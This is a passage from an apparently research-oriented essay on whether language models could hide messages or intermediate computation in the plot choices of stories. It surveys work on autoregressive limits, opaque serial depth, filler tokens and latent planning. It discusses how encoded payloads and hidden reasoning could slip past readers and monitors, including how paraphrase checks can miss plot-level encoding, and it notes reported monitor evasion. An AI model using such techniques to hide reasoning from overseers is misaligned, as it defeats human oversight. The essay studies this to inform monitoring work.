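With three choices, there are only eight plots to consider, but in a real text the number of possible continuations grows exponentially with the number of tokens left. Zhang, Dang and colleagues (2023) point out in *Tractable Control for Autoregressive Language Generation* that the exact calculation is often intractable even for a condition as simple as a keyword at the end of a sentence.

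They get around this by training a much simpler model to imitate the language model. The simpler model can efficiently calculate the chance that a continuation will contain the required keywords, and the language model supplies the usual probabilities. The method also works for any condition that can be checked by a finite automaton, which is a program that reads the text once from left to right with a fixed amount of memory. The even-or-odd count is such a condition, because the program only has to remember whether the count so far is even. Scribner, Vergari and Belle (2026), in *Tractable Hierarchical Control of Autoregressive Language Models*, extended the method to the kind of grammar behind formats such as SQL and JSON, where brackets can be nested.

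These conditions concern exact strings, though, and there are countless ways to write that Marta travels alone. *TRACE Back from the Future* (2025) raises this problem for qualities such as style and persona, which have no simple logical definition. It instead estimates how likely the continuations are to have the desired quality. An estimate may well be good enough for a plot too, since a model that estimated the 90% chance as 80% would still usually give Marta a friend.

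All of these methods rely on a separate program to do the looking ahead. A model writing by itself would have to include the value of the possible continuations in its own scores for the next token. Blondel, Sander and colleagues (2025), in *Autoregressive Language Models are Secretly Energy-Based Models*, show that such scores always exist. For any preference over whole texts up to some maximum length, they define

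$$q(s, y) = r(s, y) + V(s \oplus y), \qquad V(s) = \log \sum_j e^{q(s, j)}$$

Here $s$ is the text so far, $y$ is the next token and $s \oplus y$ is the text with $y$ added. The reward $r$ is what the token itself contributes, and $V$ combines the value of everything that could follow. Nothing follows the last token, so its score $q$ is just its reward, and one can compute the other scores by working backwards to the first token. A model that picks tokens by $q$ produces whole texts in exactly the preferred proportions.

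Producing one token at a time is therefore no obstacle in itself. In principle, training could give a model scores that already take the rest of the story into account. But the result allows functions of any size, and working backwards through every possible text is infeasible in practice. Noci, Bachmann and colleagues also argue in *Thinking into the Future* that ordinary next-token training discourages looking ahead, because it makes the model commit to one token at each step without exploring several continuations.

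### Easy to check but hard to write

For some conditions, no model of reasonable size can have the right scores. *Limitations of Autoregressive Models and Their Alternatives* (Lin, Jaech and colleagues, 2021) describes texts that consist of a logical formula followed by a solution, a list of true and false values that makes the formula true. A finished text is easy to check by putting the values into the formula. But to write the first value after a given formula, the model has to know whether any solution starts with "true". That amounts to solving the satisfiability problem, for which nobody knows an efficient general method.

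The proof assumes that problems of this kind can't be solved efficiently, even with a moderately large table of precomputed advice. This is slightly stronger than the usual assumption that P is not equal to NP. If this holds, more training doesn't help, and the model's size would have to grow faster than any polynomial in the length of the text. Lin and colleagues prove that even approximating the probabilities to within a constant factor can be this hard.

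A hidden message could pose the same kind of problem. Suppose the receiver reads the message by applying a secret function to all of a story's plot choices at once, as in the method of Hopper and colleagues. The receiver can do this instantly, but the writer gets almost no guidance when choosing, say, between an island and a desert as the setting, because either one leaves about one continuation in $2^b$ that gives the right message. Unless the model can work backwards through the function, it only finds out near the end whether the story will encode the message, and by then it may have too few choices left to repair it.

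But this theory doesn't rule out much in a short story, because it describes how the difficulty grows with length. Lin and colleagues also leave open whether most conditions that are easy to check are hard to write for. Ten yes-or-no plot choices have only 1,024 combinations, which a computer could go through almost instantly. A model is limited by how much of that work it can do before it has to produce the next word.

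Models can fail to meet far easier conditions. Scribner and colleagues asked four open models for a short sequence of correctly nested brackets of two types. None did this reliably, including the largest, DeepSeek V4 Pro, which has 1.6 trillion parameters. All four did worse with pairs such as < > and { }, which are less common in examples of this task. A writer only has to remember which brackets are open and leave enough room to close them, so the models didn't fail because the task is intractable. The effect of unfamiliar brackets suggests that the models had partly learned common patterns instead of a general procedure. A model that relies on common patterns may also struggle to follow an unfamiliar joint code, although brackets are very different from plots.

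### What notes would change

Lin and colleagues also show that hidden notes remove the limit if the model writes them before the visible text. The model can then choose a solution and write a formula to fit it. Notes written after the text add nothing, because the model has already made its choices.

A forum post, *theoretical limitations of autoregressive models*, gives a simpler example of why the order matters. A model that writes two large primes and then their product only has to multiply. If it has to write the product first, it must then factor that number, which is believed to be very hard. The post compares this to a mystery novel, where inventing clues for a known culprit is much easier than working out a culprit from clues already on the page. It concludes that a model writing token by token couldn't write such a novel the way people do.

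This conclusion is too pessimistic for a hidden message. The payload is in the prompt and stays the same throughout, so the model can use it when choosing every token. If the code uses the culprit's identity to carry two bits, the payload determines the culprit before the first clue appears. The post itself suggests getting around the problem by putting a secret random string in the prompt, and a payload can serve the same purpose.

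Hiding becomes difficult again when the model has to work out the payload itself, for example when the culprit stands for the answer to a hidden calculation. Without notes where it could write the answer down once, the model has to work it out again whenever a clue depends on it, or recover it from clues it has already written.

The lack of revision therefore does little to stop a model from hiding a few given facts with a separate code. This is true even with error correction, because the payload also determines the extra bits, and each of them can have its own plot choice. The model can still use a joint code if it can keep a simple running count or has enough freedom at the end to repair the message. A code becomes impractical when the writer can find a fitting story only by finishing one and checking it, as with a secret function of the whole plot and a payload of 20 bits.

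Long payloads can cause problems even with a separate code, because the story has to make sense as a whole. If the seventh of forty facts requires the captain to drown and the thirtieth requires him to get married, a writer who can revise a draft can change the drowned man to the captain's brother, but a model writing in one go has to notice the conflict before it writes the drowning.

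## How much can a model compute before it writes the next word?

Suppose a model is about to write that a captain drowns, but the plot requires him to marry later. Whether it detects the conflict in time depends on how much it can compute in the forward passes before it writes the drowning, and that depends on how information moves through the model.

### Up, across, and down only through a word

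Almost all current language models are transformers, which process text in a stack of layers. Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, has 62 layers. The model holds a long list of numbers for every position in the text, and each layer updates these lists. One part of the layer, attention, brings in information from earlier positions, and the rest processes it. Each layer can use only the output of the layer below it.

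Information moves up through the layers and from earlier tokens to later ones. It returns to the first layer only when the model writes a token, which becomes part of the input for the next pass.

Suppose a model with 62 layers computes a result at layer 40 while writing the tenth word of a story. The model stores its internal states, so at the two-hundredth word, layer 41 can read the result without recomputing it. But layers 1 to 40 can't use it, which leaves only 22 layers for anything that depends on it. If the next step takes until layer 55, a later word can build on that step only from layer 56 onwards. A hidden chain of steps can therefore run through at most 62 layers, however many passes the story takes.

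Each token the model writes goes back into the first layer, but it carries little information. Gemma's vocabulary has 262,144 tokens, so one token can carry at most 18 bits, and far fewer if it has to make sense in the story.

### What shallow circuits can't do

A circuit is a network of simple gates, and its depth is the number of gates on the longest path from input to output. A circuit is shallow if its depth stays the same as the input gets longer. A transformer's forward pass is a shallow circuit because a longer text makes it wider but adds no layers. The relevant class of shallow circuits is TC⁰, whose gates include one that outputs whether most of its inputs are on.

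He, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Ceiling of a Task*, define the ceiling of a task as the best accuracy that any shallow circuit can reach on it:

$$\mathrm{shallow}_n = \sup_{C}\ \Pr_{x}\,[\,C(x) = y(x)\,]$$

Here $x$ is a random input of length $n$, $y(x)$ is the right answer, and $C$ ranges over circuits of a given constant depth whose size grows at most polynomially with $n$. They prove that a model can't beat this ceiling if we replace its chain of thought with something that doesn't depend on the chain's content, such as a row of dots. The theorem holds no matter how the model was trained.

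The main test by He and colleagues uses a group of sixty moves, which can be pictured as the rotations that leave a regular icosahedron looking the same. The model reads a series of rotations and has to name the single rotation they amount to. Order matters, so for long series, counting how often each rotation occurs works no better than a blind guess, which is right one time in sixty, or 1.7%. Small transformers that wrote down the running result after every rotation solved every series, up to 128 rotations long. When the researchers replaced these notes with filler, random tokens or a template, accuracy fell to between 1.5 and 1.9%.

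Other models could not write notes, although their training had included the running result at every position. Models with two layers could track about 8 rotations, those with four about 30, and those with eight about 110, regardless of the length of the series.

Some long calculations are easy, however. When the moves were steps around a clock with sixty hours, where order doesn't matter, four-layer models solved series of 128 steps without notes. The even-or-odd code in the story about Marta works like a clock with two hours, so a single pass can in principle compute it.

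A large model may still fail to do it. He and colleagues gave Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters the same problems in words, along with a table of what each rotation does. Without a chain of thought, no model got more than 3% right, even with only four moves and even on the clock problems. The rules were new to the models, as the rules of a private code would be.

### Look-ups that depend on one another

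Limits of this kind usually rest on unproven assumptions about what shallow circuits can't do. Chen, Peng and Wu (2024), in *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer*, proved the first one for models with several layers that needs no such assumption. In their task, the prompt contains the tables of $L$ functions and then a query $w$, and the model has to compute

$$i_1 = f_1(w_1), \quad i_2 = f_2(w_2, i_1), \quad \dots, \quad i_L = f_L(w_L, i_{L-1})$$

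Each look-up needs the result of the one before. It also needs a piece of the query, which comes last in the prompt, so the positions that hold the tables can't do part of the work in advance. A transformer with $L$ layers fails at this task whenever

$$Hdp \le n^{2^{-4L}}$$

where $H$ is the number of attention units per layer, $d$ is the size of each, $p$ is the number of bits in each of the model's numbers and $n$ is the length of the prompt. With one more layer, a far smaller model can do it. So can a model with a single layer if it writes down the $L$ results as it goes.

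A model can follow a chain of look-ups in far fewer layers when it can start in the middle of the chain. *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth* (Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky, 2024) studies chains in which each item in the text points to an earlier one. In the first round, the model finds where each item points. In the second, it combines pairs of these results to find where two links lead from each item, and in the third it finds where four links lead. The distance doubles each round, so following $k$ links takes only about $\log k$ layers.

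Kurtulush (2026), in *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts*, calculated how long a prompt must be before Chen and colleagues' theorem guarantees failure. For Qwen-2.5-7B, which has 28 layers, the answer is about $10^{10^{34}}$ tokens. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out anything a model might do in a story, and the ceilings likewise describe what happens as inputs grow without limit.

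But experiments with ordinary questions show the same pattern at realistic lengths. Kurtulush had three open models answer either immediately or after a chain of thought. The chain raised accuracy by an average of 61 percentage points on grade-school maths problems, but by only 3 points on general knowledge questions. Immediate answers became less accurate as problems took more steps, while the accuracy of answers after a chain stayed roughly level. When he and his colleagues replaced Qwen3-32B's chains with filler on the 2024 AIME, an American competition for strong high-school students, the model's accuracy fell by 82 percentage points.

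### Counting the steps

In *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) calculate how much hidden work a particular model has room for, using a measure they call opaque serial depth. This is the length of the longest chain of computation a model can do between two points where a person could read what it is doing. For an ordinary language model, these points are the tokens, so the opaque serial depth is the depth of one forward pass.

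Counting layers would be simpler, but some layers do more than others. Brown-Cohen and colleagues break everything down into steps that either combine two numbers, for example by adding or multiplying them, or apply a function to one. The depth of a network that computes the function $f_\theta$ is then

$$\mathrm{Depth}(f_\theta) = \min_{C}\ \max_{P \text{ in } C}\ \mathrm{Length}(P)$$

In words, we compare the longest path $P$ through each circuit $C$ that computes the same function, and choose the circuit whose longest path is shortest. We only allow circuits that are not much larger than the network. Otherwise a huge table of all possible inputs and answers would count, and almost any calculation would look shallow.

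Their small example has one input, two hidden layers of four units each, and one output. Each hidden unit replaces a negative result with zero.

- In the first hidden layer, every unit multiplies the input by a number and then removes negatives, which takes 2 steps.
- In the second, every unit multiplies four inputs at once (1 step), adds the four products in pairs (2 steps) and removes negatives (1 step), which makes 4.
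- The output multiplies four inputs and adds the products, which takes 3.

The total is 9. Adding four numbers takes two steps because the first two additions happen at the same time. In general, adding $n$ numbers takes about $\log_2 n$ steps.

The same method gives Gemma 3 27B a depth of at most

$$11{,}322 + 20\log_2 T$$

where $T$ is the length of the text in tokens. Ten of the model's layers look at the whole text, and each adds up numbers from all $T$ positions twice, hence the 20. The other 52 layers look back only over a fixed window. For a text of 600 tokens the formula gives about 11,500. At the model's maximum of 128,000 tokens it gives 11,662. The text is more than 200 times as long, but the depth has grown by just over one per cent.

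These figures are upper bounds. Nobody knows how to find the shallowest circuit for a large network, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues built one circuit that performs the network's computation and measured its depth. A better-designed circuit might be much shallower. The steps are also tiny, with about 180 in each layer of Gemma, and the model may need several layers to recall one fact, so 11,662 is not the number of thoughts the model can have between two words.

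The number also depends on conventions. Redwood Research's *An operationalization of opaque serial depth*, a proposal from an AI safety organization, allows a gate to compute any function of two values. Its rule of thumb is

$$\text{layers} \times \left(4\lceil\log_2 \text{width}\rceil + \lceil\log_2 T\rceil + 17\right)$$

where the width is the length of the list of numbers at each position. A standard transformer with Gemma's dimensions would come to about 5,300, less than half of the other figure. Depth is therefore useful mainly for comparing models under one convention. By Redwood Research's count, no open model that reasons in text exceeds 17,000, and the depth of open models has hardly grown in recent years.

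### How many minutes of human work?

Silent reasoning has kept improving even though depth has barely changed. Ward, Gould, Woodruff and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, tested 14 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.5, on 43 benchmarks in maths, coding, general knowledge and other areas. The models had to answer without writing out any reasoning. For each question, the researchers measured or estimated how long a person would need with pencil, paper and a calculator. They then fitted an S-shaped curve to each model's success rate against this human time and found the time at which the curve crosses 50%.

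For GPT-5.5 this time horizon is about three minutes. Across all the models it has doubled every 373 days, with a 95% interval from 167 to 691 days. As a check, the researchers also measured each question's difficulty by the fewest reasoning tokens that an older model, o3-mini, needed to solve it. On that scale GPT-5.5 reaches about 1,500 tokens, and the horizon has doubled every 437 days.

If the trend continues, the time horizon will reach about seven minutes by 2028. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, has probably passed that. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*, a follow-up that uses 37 of the benchmarks, estimates the model's time horizon at 15 to 40 minutes, with a plausible range from 8 minutes to an hour. The UK AI Security Institute's estimate, based on maths alone, is 30 minutes.

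The estimate for Astra is uncertain because the model scored at least 98% on ten of the benchmarks, which leaves little variation to fit a curve to. The short-answer benchmarks alone gave a horizon of two and a half hours. The researchers then added ten imaginary benchmarks with tasks of 2 to 96 hours, assumed that Astra would fail all of them, and got 19 minutes. One commenter asked what evidence supported that assumption. The reply was that Astra already fails many short puzzles, such as 69% of the sudokus, so it would surely fail long ones. The estimate therefore depends partly on tasks that nobody has run, though the assumption seems reasonable.

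A single figure also doesn't show how widely Astra's horizon varies by benchmark, from 15 seconds for one type of number puzzle to 2.6 hours for a test of spotting sabotage.

Subramani's post *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning* is closer to a pure test of sequential steps. It compares Astra with an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, on made-up questions in which each fact leads to the next. In one series, the model must name the chemical element whose atomic number equals the number of letters in an inventor's surname. A capital city's airport is named after the inventor, and the versions of the question differ in how they identify the capital.

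| How the question identifies the capital | Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
| --- | --- | --- |
| By name (Belgrade) | 100% | 30% |
| As the farthest-downstream capital on the Danube | 70% | 0% |
| The same, but the Danube is "the longest river flowing through Ulm" | 62% | 4% |
| The same, but Ulm is Albert Einstein's birthplace | 20% | 0% |

Each version ran only 20 or 50 times, so the gap between 70% and 62% could be due to chance, but the overall decline is clear. Subramani concludes that Astra can manage four or five linked facts, compared with two or three for Sol.

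The time a person needs for a task is evidently a poor measure of how much sequential work it requires. A person who knew the facts could answer any of these questions in under two minutes, yet they are not easy for a model with a horizon of 15 to 40 minutes. Some work takes a person half an hour, but a model can do it all at once or has memorized it. Other work takes a person a minute but requires more sequential steps than the model's layers allow.

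Subramani suspects that Astra does better because it is a looped transformer, one that runs the same layers more than once before it writes a token. A model normally can't retrieve a fact stored in an early layer once its computation has passed that layer, but a loop gives it another chance. Looping could matter even though Astra's depth is apparently within a factor of two of GPT-4's. But Sebastian Raschka, who writes a newsletter on language models, still treats the details of Astra's architecture as rumour.

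### Dots that help

Meaningless text in the prompt can also improve the answers a model gives without writing out its reasoning. The forum post *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, by Ryan Greenblatt, reports that Claude Opus 4.5 solved 45% of a set of fairly easy competition problems when it had to answer immediately. It solved 51% when the prompt listed the numbers from 1 to 300 after the problem. Three hundred words of lorem ipsum, a mock Latin placeholder text, worked just as well, and so did repeating the problem. Models released before 2024 had shown no such gain in earlier tests.

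Astra gains more. On competition maths it went from 77% to about 89% with 500 numbers as filler.

Brauer, Verdun and Marks (*Reading Between the Dots*, 2026) looked inside two open models to see what the filler does. On small systems of equations, filler raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy from 31% to 61% and Kimi K2's from 18% to 36%. In a task that asked for the sum of two facts, such as the atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon, the first fact appeared in the model's internal states during the early dots, the second during later dots, and the sum just before the answer. When DeepSeek got the sum wrong, its internal states usually still contained both facts, but it had failed to add them.

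To test whether the model uses the states at the dots, Brauer and colleagues copied them from one question to another and changed nothing else. In a task with one fact, the first question's answer rose from about 96th place to 11th in the model's ranking of possible answers to the second question, and the model gave that answer in 13% of cases.

Filler dots give the model more positions at which to compute, but they don't let it run a longer chain of steps. The model doesn't choose the dots based on what it has worked out, so they can't carry a result back to the bottom layer. Consistent with this, measurements showed intermediate results appearing over the dots in the same order, from lower layers to higher ones, as when the model answered without filler.

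The words of a story might also serve as filler, since they give the model hundreds of extra positions. Another model, Kimi K2.5, benefited even from filler it wrote itself. Its accuracy on the equations rose from 29% to 46% when it counted to 25 before answering. But counting takes little computation, whereas writing a story uses much of the same machinery as solving a problem, so the gain from a story may well be smaller.

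### Looking up a message and working one out

Hiding a message that the model already has mostly takes only a few sequential steps. When the story about Marta reaches the crossing, the model has to find which bit of the payload the weather stands for, read that bit, and look up whether it means a storm. These are two or three linked look-ups in the prompt. On a benchmark of look-up chains up to ten links long, GPT-5.5 scored 63% and Astra scored 100%, both without a chain of thought.

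A longer message requires more chains but doesn't make each one longer. Forty facts require forty short chains, and the model can follow each one when it reaches the relevant part of the story. Depth therefore doesn't prevent the model from hiding a long message with a separate code.

The model can probably catch the problem with the captain's wedding too. It has to compare the drowning with each of the other 39 facts to see that a drowned man can't marry, and attention can make all these comparisons at once. Conflicts that take several steps to find are harder. Suppose the captain must marry the harbour master's daughter, she never leaves the island, and the only boat to the island sinks in the second scene. A model that can link four or five facts may notice the conflict in time, but one that can link only two or three may well miss it and write that the boat sinks.

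Computing the payload is harder because each step depends on the one before. Subramani showed Astra and Sol one worked example of an unfamiliar cipher and asked them to decode a second message without reasoning. Neither succeeded in any of 20 attempts. On a benchmark of hash calculations, which scramble an input step by step, Astra scored 20% and GPT-5.5 scored 4%. A code that applies a secret function to the whole plot also requires this kind of calculation. But if somebody else encrypts the payload beforehand, the model only has to look up the result.

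Better reasoning without a chain of thought doesn't seem to have made models better at encoding hidden messages so far. Between GPT-5.5 and Astra, accuracy without a chain of thought rose from 39% to 77% on competition maths and from 1% to 55% on a set of abstract visual puzzles. On a benchmark of encoding hidden messages, accuracy rose from 74% to 75%.

### When the words hide the working

All these limits assume that people can read what the model writes. Brown-Cohen and colleagues end every hidden chain of computation at the next token, because a person can read that token and see how far the model has got. By their count, a 600-token story has the same opaque serial depth as its last forward pass.

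The assumption fails if the model hides an intermediate result in the story and reads it back later. The text then carries the result back to the first layer, and the model can use all its layers again to continue the hidden computation. If every token could do this, the bound for a 600-token story would be about 600 times 11,500, or nearly seven million steps. Brown-Cohen and colleagues cite proofs that transformers can support hidden computation in text that no monitor could detect, and they expect that enough fine-tuning would teach a model to do it. Ward and colleagues call their time horizons a lower bound partly for the same reason.

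Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest two ways to judge whether a text is readable in this sense. One is to check whether people can answer questions about the model's reasoning from the text alone. The other is to look at how the model was trained. A model that learned to imitate human writing should use words in their ordinary senses, but this argument weakens the more its training rewards other things. Redwood Research uses a simpler rule that counts text as readable if the model first learned to write from human material, even if later training makes its reasoning illegible. This rule makes depth easy to calculate before training begins, but a model's depth then stays the same even if it learns to hide its reasoning in its text.

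A third check is to paraphrase the text and see whether the model's performance drops. Brown-Cohen and colleagues expect a paraphrase to destroy any content that people can't understand. This holds for results hidden in the wording. But if the island itself stands for an intermediate result, that result survives the paraphrase, so the model's performance doesn't drop and the test wrongly classifies the story as readable.

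A plot can store very few intermediate results, which helps the monitor. The running result in the rotation task has sixty possible values, so storing it takes 5.9 bits. Ten plot choices carry 13.6 bits in total, enough to store it twice. In He and colleagues' experiments, a chain of thought solved the task only if it recorded the result after every rotation. All the small details of a 500-word story together carry an estimated 1,200 bits or so, which could store about 200 results, but only if the model could choose nearly all of those details to suit the calculation and still tell a sensible story. Even two stored results would help the model, however, since each gives it another full run through its layers.

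OpenAI looked for signs of something similar in Astra's chains of thought. According to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), it saw no evidence of reasoning hidden in ordinary, seemingly unrelated text, although Astra is harder to monitor than Sol and can sometimes evade monitors when told to. OpenAI infers that the risk of evasion may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning. But chains of thought differ from stories, and more direct evidence comes from experiments in which researchers tell a model to hide a calculation in its text and read it back.

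## Do models plan a text before they write it?

A model that doesn't look ahead may have to write that Marta loses her cello on a calm sea because the hidden message requires it. To spread a message over a plot without such oddities, the model needs an internal representation of the later event that shapes the sentences before it. Researchers call this latent planning because the plan itself never appears in the text.

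*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) sets two conditions for planning. The first is forward planning, in which an internal representation of a word or idea causes the model to write it later, beyond the next token. The second is backward planning, in which the same representation also causes the model to write a lead-up that suits it. For example, a model about to continue "The capital of Texas" may already represent Austin, and removing that representation may stop it from writing "Austin". This would be forward planning but not backward planning, because the model would have written "is" next whatever the capital was.

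### "Rabbit" before the line begins

The best-known evidence comes from a single couplet in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025). The researchers gave the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. The model continued, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". It could have improvised this line by writing any sensible words and looking for a rhyme only at the end.

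Lindsey and colleagues broke down the model's activations, the lists of numbers it computes at each position, into features. A feature is a pattern in the activations that often stands for one concept, such as a word or a sound. At the line break, before the model began the second line, features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active.

When the researchers then suppressed the feature for "rabbit", the model tended to end the line with "habit" instead. When they injected a feature for "green" that they had found in another poem, the model became likely to end the line with "green", even though it doesn't rhyme. The change worked only when they made it at the line-break token.

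The plan also affected the middle of the line. The "rabbit" features activated features for comparisons, which helped produce the word "like". Without the "rabbit" features, the model wrote a transition that suited "habit".

In a random sample of 25 poems, injecting "rabbit" or "green" produced the planned ending 70% of the time. Some of the new lines are natural, such as "Upon the meadow's verdant green" after a line about moonlight. Others are forced, like the one about a bot "who tried to be helpful and green". One injection of "rabbit" produced "a timid hare", which suggests that the feature stands for the animal more than for the exact word. This makes it more plausible that someone could hide a message in a text's meaning.

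Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. Either their method missed such features in the other poems or the model doesn't always plan.

A smaller model completed the same couplet without any plan that researchers could find. In *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025) gave the carrot line to Gemma-2-2B, an open Google model, which continued, "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." They looked for features that pointed to "habit" and that, when suppressed, changed the next word, at least one word after that, and the ending. No features met all these conditions, and those for "habit" mattered only just before the model wrote the word.

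The same model did plan in some programming tasks. In one, it had to sort a list by the second element of each item, which meant writing a "1" several tokens later. When the researchers suppressed the feature for that "1", the model closed the bracket immediately instead of writing the comma that led up to the "1". A model may therefore plan in one task and improvise in another, and a good rhyme is poor evidence that it planned.

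### From "accountant" to "an"

Hanna and Ameisen studied how planning changes with model size in Qwen-3, a family of open models, using five sizes from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. Their simplest task requires planning only one word ahead. It starts a sentence such as "Someone who handles financial records is", for which the correct continuation is "an accountant". To choose "an" over "a", the model has to represent "accountant" before it writes the article.

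Models of every size wrote "a" correctly more than 80% of the time, but the two smallest also wrote "a" whenever they should have written "an". Accuracy on "an" rose with size, but only the 14-billion-parameter model exceeded 80%. In a similar task about counting animals, the smaller models computed the right number and still wrote "there are 1 dog", so lack of knowledge doesn't explain their failures.

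Features for the coming noun were active before the model wrote the article. Setting them to zero made "an" less likely where the model had succeeded. Multiplying them by five made "an" much more likely where it had failed, even in the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. Boosting random features didn't help. Neither change to the noun features had much effect on "a", presumably because "a" is the default and the model doesn't need to plan ahead to write it.

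The "accountant" feature works largely through other features that select the article, rather than favouring "an" directly because the two words often occur together. When Hanna and Ameisen froze all the other features and repeated the test, most of the effect disappeared.

Tests of the choice between "is" and "are" gave similar results, but tests of Spanish articles didn't, because the models had few features for the upcoming noun. In a small test with Chinese measure words, which depend on the noun that follows, swapping the planned noun changed the measure word as expected in up to 52% of cases.

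Couplets call for planning over a whole line, and the results were mostly negative. The 14-billion-parameter model found a correct rhyme about 60% of the time, but it had done little planning when it began the second line. It retrieved the sound it had to match only near the end of that line, when features that detect the approaching line end directed its attention back to the first line.

Hanna and Ameisen replaced the features for that sound with those from another couplet. The larger models then ended the line with the new rhyme about 40% of the time, so the features influenced a later word. The words in between changed too, but those changes didn't make the new rhyme more likely. When the researchers removed the last word and had the steered model supply it again, it produced the new rhyme equally often after the original line and after the changed one.

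Hanna and Ameisen did find hints of planning over a few words. In some couplets, a feature for a specific word such as "night" became active shortly before the phrase "in the night". They switched on such features while the models continued fragments of children's stories. A model steered towards "dream" might write that a boy "had a recurring dream", where "recurring" prepares for the noun. But at best 10% of the 14-billion-parameter model's outputs contained the word, stayed coherent and adapted the preceding words to fit it. Smaller models did worse. Hanna and Ameisen conclude that planning several tokens ahead is rare even at 14 billion parameters, though it improves with size.

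### A plan or a look back?

A model that has to rhyme with "fright" can choose "night" before it starts the line, or it can write most of the line and then look back at "fright" to choose a rhyme. Both methods can produce the same couplet.

Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, tried to tell them apart in 14 open models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families. They first trained probes, which are simple classifiers that predict a later word from the activations at one position. In ordinary text, probes for the token eight places ahead did about as well as guessing from token frequency alone. At the line break of a couplet, probes for the rhyme word did far better, although that word was also about eight tokens away on average. The signal grew stronger with model size in all three families.

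Ma and Rui then tested whether the models use this information. They replaced the activations at the line break with those from a couplet with a different rhyme, for example one whose first line ends in "fear" instead of "fright". In Gemma-3-27B, this switched the ending to the new rhyme in 63% of samples at the most effective layer. In every other model, including Llama-3.1-70B, it had almost no effect. Replacing the activations at the word "fright" itself did switch the rhyme in most of these models. They evidently took the rhyme from that word, even though the larger ones also had information about it at the line break.

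The 63% is uncertain, with a 95% interval from 48 to 78%, because the experiment used only five pairs of prompts. Ma and Rui measured only how the line ended, so their experiment can't show whether the earlier words in the line prepared for the rhyme.

A January 2026 study, *What's the Plan?* by Maar, Paperno and colleagues, seems to contradict them. The researchers tested 23 open models and call implicit planning "a universal mechanism", present in models with as few as one billion parameters. They calculated the average difference in activations between lines with one rhyme sound and lines with another, then added it to the activations at a single token. Most models then produced the new rhyme about as often as they normally rhymed correctly.

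However, the two data sets largely agree. In all 23 models, the change worked at the last word of the first line. At the line break, it had a pronounced effect only in Gemma2 9B, which Ma and Rui didn't test, and in Gemma3 27B, the one model where they also found an effect. The dispute is mainly about what counts as a plan. Maar and colleagues count a rhyme sound that the model represents at the last word of the first line. Ma and Rui's test at the line break also requires the model to have moved this information out of the word it has to rhyme with.

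The stricter criterion seems better for judging whether a model plans a text. Changing the representation of "fright" is much like changing the prompt, and any model that can rhyme should respond to such a change, whether or not it plans. The same objection applies to the forward planning that Hanna and Ameisen report in couplets.

Maar and colleagues also tested whether the words before the rhyme prepare for it, which Ma and Rui did not. They removed the last word from the second line of each couplet and had the model complete the line without seeing the first. If the remaining words had prepared for the rhyme, the model should still tend to produce it. Every model did so more often than chance. Lines steered toward a new rhyme led up to it about as well as ordinary lines led up to the original one. In one example, steering changed Gemma2 9B's line from "Soaring above where true joy will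 sing" to "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

This is evidence of backward planning, which Hanna and Ameisen mostly failed to find in couplets, possibly because their test was different. They left the first line in place and kept steering the model, which pushed it strongly towards the new rhyme whatever the lead-up was. Maar and colleagues removed both influences, so their test could detect even a weak hint in the lead-up.

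But removing only the last word can't show whether a line builds towards "light" from the start or turns towards it three words before the end. The second seems more likely for most of these models. In Gemma2 9B, the two components that carried the rhyme information mattered mainly towards the end of the line. Hanna and Ameisen's "in the night" is also only a short phrase.

### Predicting the animal in a story

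Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025) made a much larger claim in *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs*: that models plan at least part of their whole response as soon as they have read the prompt. They had open models write stories with an animal character and trained probes on the activations at the end of the prompt, before the first word of the story. The probes picked the right animal out of four much more often than by chance. Other probes predicted properties such as the length of an answer.

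Hanna and Ameisen reject this inference. A program that prints 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on is perfectly predictable, but it doesn't plan. Likewise, if a prompt mentions a forest, the text that follows is more likely to mention a fox than a whale. A probe can learn to predict this from the activations for "forest" even if the model doesn't choose the animal until it writes the animal's name.

To test the claim, they gave models the first sentence of a children's story and asked for one more sentence that introduced an animal. Their probes worked here too, scoring 0.6 to 0.7 out of 1 for Llama-3-8B. They then replaced all the activations at the prompt's last token with those from a different story. If those activations had already determined the animal, the other story's animal should have appeared. It appeared in fewer than 10% of cases in every model, and usually the animal didn't change. The words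 before the animal were also too general to suggest a plan, since many animals could replace the fox in "a small, curious fox".

However, the swap changed only one position, and the model could still read the rest of the original prompt, so a plan spread over several positions could have survived. Hanna and Ameisen acknowledge that if several features determine the animal, an experimenter would have to change all of them. They also note that the swap worked better in Llama-3-8B, the only one of their models that Dong and colleagues also tested, than in the others. Their experiment therefore undermines the evidence for a plan but does not prove that there is none.

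Dong and colleagues also applied their probes at later points in the stories. Accuracy started high, fell in the middle and rose again just before the animal appeared. They suggest that the model starts with a plan, then writes more locally, and that the context finally makes the choice of animal clearer. But they had trained the probes at the end of the prompt, so accuracy may have dipped only because the model represents the same information differently in the middle of the story.

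### Events in whole stories

*Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (Jung, Kim and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing whether models plan a plot. Four open models of 24 to 32 billion parameters wrote 2,000 stories from the request "Write a long story", without a chain of thought. Another language model then marked 23,355 important events, about 12 per story, and gave each one or more labels for what it changed: a character's mind, the relations between characters, or the outside world.

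Jung and colleagues trained probes on the model's activations at the end of each event to predict the labels of later events. For at least four events ahead, the probes did better than a constant guess based on how common each label was. But a careful reader can often guess what kind of event is coming, so they also trained predictors that had access only to the text so far. The probes reliably beat these predictors for the next event, but not for later ones. Much of the probes' success may therefore come from what the story already suggests.

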